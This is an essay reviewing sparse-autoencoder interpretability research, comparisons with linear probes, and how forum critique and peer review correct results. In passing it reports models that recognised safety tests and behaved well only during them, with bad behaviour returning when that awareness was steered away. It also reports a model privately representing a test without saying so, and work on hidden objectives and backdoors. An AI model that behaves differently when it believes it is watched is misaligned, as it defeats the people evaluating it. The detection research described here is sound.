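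Other methods can also find such faults. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. One such method was to run a linear probe over ordinary text and read the passages that activated it most. According to Smith and colleagues, who describe the same study, SAE classifiers had an advantage only when many of the labels were wrong, and possibly when there was little data. The two teams shared some members, including Nanda, so their results aren't fully independent.

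*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the second study's results as substantially more negative than those in the same researchers' earlier forum post. It also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. Newer SAEs reconstruct activations better but don't necessarily produce better classifiers.

Anthropic had reported that SAE classifiers had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. This lets a classifier use evidence scattered through a long text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes with an attention mechanism, which can also combine evidence from many tokens, performed about as well.

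Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research less priority, at least for a time. They planned instead to study models trained to deceive, models that reason before answering, and differences between models. They wrote that the probing results alone would not have changed their plans. Other researchers had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models and removing knowledge from them, and most of the successes were in narrow or contrived settings. The team didn't consider SAEs useless, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

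### Objections to DeepMind's conclusion

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued with members of the team on X and copied the exchange into the comments. Marks thought the experiment didn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well, because even a perfect SAE might give sparse classifiers no advantage on unfamiliar data. In Marks's view, the idea that failed was a more general one, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.

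Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. He would have been content if the SAE had come close, but the size of the gap suggested to him that it hadn't found the right concepts. He also repeated that this was only one of many results behind the decision. His answer is a good reason to prefer probes for this task, but it doesn't settle what the failure shows about the SAE's quality, which was Marks's point.

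Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but had learned to rely on gender. They removed the features that a person judged to be about gender, and needed no labelled data that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that the method would work on harder tasks.

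He still expected interpretability to be most valuable where no dataset can separate the right behaviour from the wrong one. A model that gives the answer it thinks is correct may behave identically, on every question people can check, to one that gives the answer its user thinks is correct. Probes trained without labels had the same difficulty with Alice's opinions. A commenter doubted that such cases would be common in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

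Marks argued that when a simple classifier beats an SAE, people should usually become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole. He didn't count a linear probe as interpretability if people use its direction only for classification. *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* also excludes such probes, because they make no use of human understanding.

Another commenter thought DeepMind's test was unfair because it began with a human concept. If the model's own category differs slightly from the benchmark's, a good SAE should find the model's category, so a linear probe trained on the benchmark's labels will score higher. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be a better test of whether an SAE describes the model, although a developer who wants to block harmful requests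 would still choose the probe.

The most common defence was that SAEs can find things nobody thought to look for. Nanda agreed that this was still promising, but it was a weaker claim than the original hope of a complete and precise list of a model's concepts. One participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which give a useful first look at data but often divide it in inconvenient ways. Once researchers have a hypothesis, a method trained with labels will probably test it better. Marks agreed with this description and said he had never relied on the original hope.

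Other methods can work as well as SAEs even for discovery. Marks mentioned an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to an SAE. This kind of search requires access to the training data but not to the model's activations.

### Features compared with single neurons

A linear probe has the advantage of being trained on labels, so one might also compare SAE features with something that needs no training. The second track of the MIB benchmark includes such a comparison. It tests whether a method can find the part of an activation vector that carries a particular variable.

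In a multiple-choice question, for example, the variable might be the position of the correct answer. The researcher takes two prompts whose answers are in different positions and copies the selected features from the first to the second. If the features carry the position and nothing else, the model should answer the second prompt with the option in the position that was correct in the first. An SAE passes this test only if its features affect the model's behaviour in the expected way.

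Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. The best method was *distributed alignment search*, which learns a set of directions from examples of the desired swaps. It is unsurprising that SAEs lost to a method trained for the task, but their failure to beat the ordinary dimensions is worse for them, because researchers had turned to SAEs in the belief that those dimensions mix too many concepts to be useful. The result applies to the variables and SAEs in the benchmark, and SAE features could still be easier for a person to read.

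Recent work has made even that advantage less certain. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reviews a study by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. If that is right, researchers could read many neurons directly, without an SAE to separate their meanings. Mowshowitz considers the study important but overhyped, and warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% from earlier work, because the two figures measure different things.

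### How researchers use SAEs now

By December 2025, Nanda thought SAEs and simpler methods suited different tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he writes that SAEs are "pretty great" when researchers don't know what is happening in a model and need hypotheses, but that linear probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

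His favourite example of useful interpretability did not use an SAE. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to behave perfectly in safety tests, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real conversation. Subtracting the difference made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and bad behaviour reappeared. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress.

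Anthropic has continued to use SAEs and related methods, and some of its results answer part of Casper's criticism. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. The model normally answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came first. The researchers traced the cause using features from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE. Features for harm and refusal made certain attention heads attend less to the correct answer. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

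The researchers started from a behaviour and looked for its cause, rather than editing a feature because it was easy to find. The recovery in accuracy is strong evidence that the feature matters, but it doesn't show that an SAE-like method was the best way to find it. A refusal direction calculated from the difference in activations between two sets of prompts might also have restored accuracy.

In June 2026 Anthropic called SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Its researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model does something worrying, and look for active features that might describe a more general tendency, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. DeepMind's team had also expected SAEs to be good for this kind of exploratory work.

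The same update describes SAEs as unwieldy because they give a separate set of active features for every token, many of which concern grammar or particular words. With 50 active features per token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 feature activations to look through. The researchers tried averaging the model's activations over each conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages, which would leave only 50 active features per turn.

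In one test, a language model used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, succeeding 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often respond to particular phrases. But in a second test, it preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. In one example, a chatbot wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary features were mostly about numbers, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Both tests compare one SAE with another, not with a simpler method. Anyone who read the conversation would also notice the mistake, so an SAE is more useful for things the transcript doesn't reveal.

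Newer methods that need no labels may take over some of this work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the list of sparse features with written text. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, another rebuilds the vector from that description, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and it helped reveal cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

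Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents given these descriptions did better than the baselines, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. This is closer to the evidence Casper had asked for, because the task doesn't depend on a hand-picked feature and the method is compared with others. The result is evidence for discovery without labels, but not for sparse features. In October 2026 Anthropic reported improvements to another alternative, the *Jacobian lens*, which uses a single linear map to read out the concepts a model represents at each layer.

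Anthropic has also moved away from the goal that first made SAEs attractive. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring activations for problems that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey argues that such monitoring is becoming more urgent because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Linear probes can also monitor activations, so this argument doesn't favour SAEs over simpler methods.

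## Whether forum critique works as a form of review

Casper's predictions, Huben's count of board features and DeepMind's negative results all appeared on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where no referee checks a critique before people read it. At least one forum critique, Nanda's post on Othello-GPT, overturned a conclusion that conference referees had accepted. But forum critics also make mistakes, and people who read only the original papers may never hear of a correction.

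### What a quick retest needs

Nanda could reanalyse Othello-GPT in a weekend because Li and colleagues had released the model's weights, the games and their code. He wrote that the project would have been impossible otherwise. Three of the original researchers gave him comments and advice, and he released his own code so that others could build on it.

The SAEs that Bloom released for GPT-2 small got a similar test within weeks. Sam Marks commented under the announcement that they seemed to get much worse on passages longer than those used in training, and Anders (2024) followed this up in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. Bloom had trained the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and Anders ran them on 100,000 tokens of web text in passages of 1,024. The SAEs did reasonably well up to position 128. At later positions, far more features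 became active, and both the reconstructions and the model's predictions got worse, especially with the SAEs for early layers. Gurnee's post on the errors of the same SAEs appeared the next month.

Nobody outside Anthropic can do this for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, because the company hasn't released the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet. Huben had to estimate by eye, from a published graph, how often the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations were really about the bridge. Ronge and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, but a mislabelled feature in Llama doesn't prove that any particular label in Claude is wrong.

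### What peer review would add

Casper wrote that peer review normally limits problems like the sweeping claims and missing references in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but that Anthropic doesn't take part in it. Referees might well have asked for the references. But they would have had no more access to Claude than Casper had, so they couldn't have rerun the experiments.

Referees usually judge a paper from its text, even when the model is public. The machine learning conference ICLR chose the Othello paper for an oral presentation. The paper concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly, and showing that this was wrong required a new experiment, which Nanda published about five months after the paper first appeared. The peer-reviewed version of his critique came out nine months after that.

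Unlike commenters, referees can hold up a paper until it is changed. That power might have helped in the case of causal scrubbing. A commenter asked why Redwood's researchers hadn't engaged with the closely related work of Geiger, Icard and Potts, who had been publishing on causal abstraction since 2020. One of Redwood's authors replied that the team knew this work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in the post, and that they hoped to correct the omission in a later paper.

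### Mistakes in the critiques

Anders's post had a faulty figure. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote causal scrubbing, asked in the comments whether he was misreading a plot in which the model seemed to predict text better with the SAE's reconstructions than with its own activations. That would be odd, since a reconstruction normally loses information. Anders found a bug in the plotting script, posted a corrected figure, and added a note at the top of the post crediting Chan. The correction didn't change the finding about long passages.

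In another exchange under the same post, by contrast, a reader argued Anders out of a correct answer. The reader asked whether Anders's measure, the change in loss, was equivalent to the KL divergence between the original model and the altered one. Anders first said that the two were subtly different, but gave in when the reader disputed this.

Suppose the original model gives "Mary" a probability of 20% and "John" 80%, the altered model gives them 40% and 60%, and the next word is "Mary". The change in loss is

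ln 0.2 − ln 0.4 = −0.69,

while the KL divergence is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.09.

Unlike a KL divergence, a change in loss can be negative, and the two agree on average only if the next word follows the original model's probabilities. The reader had instead shown that the loss equals the KL divergence between the word that actually comes next and a single model's predictions. The mistake did little harm because none of Anders's results depended on the answer.

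Readers also proposed explanations that nobody tested. One reader suggested that the SAEs might fail on long passages because they can't represent a token's position, and proposed testing this by adding the position vector by hand when inserting the SAE's reconstruction. Anders thought position probably explained most of the error at layer 0 but doubted that it explained the error at later layers, where position makes up a much smaller part of the activations. He suggested a variant in which the SAE gets only the word's vector and the position vector is added afterwards, though he expected it to go poorly. Neither he nor the reader reported running either version of the test.

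Some numbers in the comments are imprecise. Shlegeris once gave the scores for induction heads and the parenthesis checker as "numbers like 20% and 50%", but Redwood's published scores for the full hypotheses were 35% and 72%. He may have been referring to other runs. Huben handled his numbers better. After readers criticised his experiment, he reran it and revised his count from 9 features to 33.

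An error can also stay in a post for years after its author has accepted the correction. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a LessWrong summary of the Othello paper from January 2023, reports that a model trained on championship games made more illegal moves than one trained on random games. It attributes this to the network being too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. A correction in the comments suggests the more likely reason is that there were only about 140,000 championship games, compared with 20 million random ones. About two years later, the post's author called the original explanation a "substantial error" but still hadn't edited the text, and was unsure of the etiquette for doing so.

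The author also admitted not having followed the literature closely enough to know whether anyone had refuted the Othello paper, although Nanda's reanalysis had by then been on the same site for well over a year. Anyone who reads only the summary will still think that linear probes can't recover the board state.

### How the LessWrong Review reassesses old posts

The author made these admissions in a contribution to the LessWrong Review, in which users vote each winter on posts that are one to two years old. LessWrong says the delay gives hype time to fade and flaws time to surface. The first Review began in November 2019.

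*Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the Review that began in December 2025, describes the procedure. Users nominate posts by giving them preliminary votes. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, and those that receive at least one written review go on to the final vote. Votes can have a strength of 1, 4 or 9, which use 1, 10 or 45 points respectively. Each voter has 500 points, enough for 11 votes of strength 9 or 50 of strength 4. Voters must skim the reviews before confirming their votes.

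According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, only 168 of the 5,330 posts users published in 2022 reached the final vote. For 2024, *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* counts 4,826 posts, of which 196 received a review and a positive total. Only 94 people wrote reviews.

A high rank doesn't mean that a post's claims are correct. Among posts from 2022, the causal scrubbing post came 34th and Burns's post on how CCS fits into alignment research came 50th, just high enough for the site to feature it among the year's best. LessWrong published this ranking in February 2024, after Roger, Emmons and DeepMind had all criticised CCS. Voters in the Review judge whether a post was an important intellectual contribution, which it can be even if its method turns out not to work, so they weren't necessarily wrong.

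One commenter on the announcement objected more broadly that the Review is a search for good posts, whereas testing whether LessWrong is full of false ideas would mean trying to refute the most popular posts. Another replied that one can find popular but false posts by comparing a post's original upvotes with its later rank. That comparison would identify posts that people no longer value, but it would miss false posts that people still like.

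The rules also discourage some criticism. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so a damning first review helps it qualify. A commenter suggested that critical reviews shouldn't count towards qualification. Critics do gain some visibility, since a critical review with at least 10 points of net support appears alongside the post when the site features the post.

### Redwood's exit from interpretability

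Shlegeris used the Review to assess causal scrubbing, his own team's method. He thought its main product was negative results about interpretability. These results were part of why Redwood left the field a few months later, which he was glad about, but as far as he could tell they had little influence on anyone else. He thought other researchers weren't very interested in checking whether their explanations were faithful. Redwood had also failed to convince many of them that a low score meant an explanation was seriously wrong.

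A reply listed people who had used causal scrubbing or something close to it. Besides the check of modular arithmetic, two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to Casper's interpretability puzzles, and Erik Jenner was still working on a related research agenda. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* later modelled its checks on causal scrubbing. The method therefore had more influence than Shlegeris acknowledged, though mostly on how people test explanations. In none of these examples did another group give up interpretability because of Redwood's scores.

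Redwood had other reasons for leaving besides the scores. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that the low scores shook them because they had believed the explanations they were testing. Greenblatt had meanwhile been studying how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this question because it accounts for a fairly large part of a model's loss, and he didn't know whether it would have a neat answer. He found a great many small heuristics, some dependent on details such as capitalisation, and could see no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

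In December 2022, during a week's break in Redwood's interpretability course, Shlegeris spent time alone asking himself whether the research still made sense, and became much more pessimistic about it. The team also went through possible uses of interpretability and often found an easier method that didn't require a human-readable explanation.

Redwood kept working with activations for a while. In early 2023 it looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give an advantage over studying its outputs. One project tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, while the model was running. The team began with complicated methods, some related to causal scrubbing, then found that simple baselines did better.

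Greenblatt says the literature led Redwood's team to expect a deeper understanding than researchers had, though he accepts that the team may not have read it carefully enough. Shlegeris adds that they were more inclined to look for failure than Nanda or Anthropic's researchers were. Redwood's exit is therefore fairly weak evidence about what other groups should do.

Most of Greenblatt's work on "is" and "was" remains unpublished. Forums make it easy to publish a negative result, but someone still has to write it up. A write-up of this one would have been unusually useful, because researchers tend to choose behaviours that look easy to explain, and a collection of such cases makes models seem easier to understand than they are.

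### Whether corrections reach the papers

Some forum critiques become papers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) presented the linear Othello result that December at BlackboxNLP, a peer-reviewed workshop. Their abstract opens by contrasting the earlier non-linear finding with the new linear one. Nanda considers the paper more rigorous than his post, but much terser. Hazineh and colleagues presented a separate study of the question at a NeurIPS workshop the same year.

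The latest version of Li and colleagues' original paper still describes the representation as non-linear in both the abstract and the conclusion. It cites neither Nanda's post nor the paper that followed, even though Wattenberg is an author of both papers. A reader needs a later source to learn that the conclusion was wrong, such as Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, which describes the original experiment and then the linear probes.

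Other papers have changed. Elhage and colleagues corrected their 2021 paper on its web page, but the correction concerned a bug in their own software and didn't rely on Redwood's experiments. Heap and colleagues retitled their paper on random networks, but it's unclear whether the forum reply with a similar argument or the conference's referees influenced them.

Complaints about how researchers evaluate SAEs have also appeared in the formal literature. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) raises an objection similar to Casper's, that most earlier work measured progress by proxies of unclear practical relevance, and offers a benchmark with eight measures. Kantamneni and colleagues published their comparison of SAEs with simpler probes at ICML, another major machine learning conference. In the abstract, they cite a growing number of works on the problems of current SAEs.

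### A small circle of critics

Many of these critiques come from the same few people. Nanda reanalysed Othello-GPT, supervised the trainees who called it a bag of heuristics, and co-wrote DeepMind's negative results, the ICML paper and *SAEBench*. Bloom, whose SAEs Gurnee and Anders had tested, and Marks also co-wrote *SAEBench*. The researchers who constructed false hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing used Redwood's code, course materials and computing resources, and had feedback from Shlegeris.

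To Redwood's credit, it helped people find faults in its method. Critics who know a method this well can find problems that an outside referee would miss. But people who learned the subject from one another may share assumptions that none of them thinks to question, so several critiques from this group shouldn't count as independent findings.

Some of the people best placed to criticise a result may also stay silent. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say some people at Anthropic are as annoyed as they are by the company's interpretability work but don't talk about it. They name nobody, so the claim is hard to check. Olah and Marks have answered critics at length under their own names, but both were mostly defending interpretability.

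The circle is closer to academic research than it was when a commenter had to remind Redwood's team about Geiger's work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. Geiger, Wattenberg and Bau co-wrote it with others including Casper and Joseph Miller, who had tested how much the indirect object circuit's score depends on the type of ablation.
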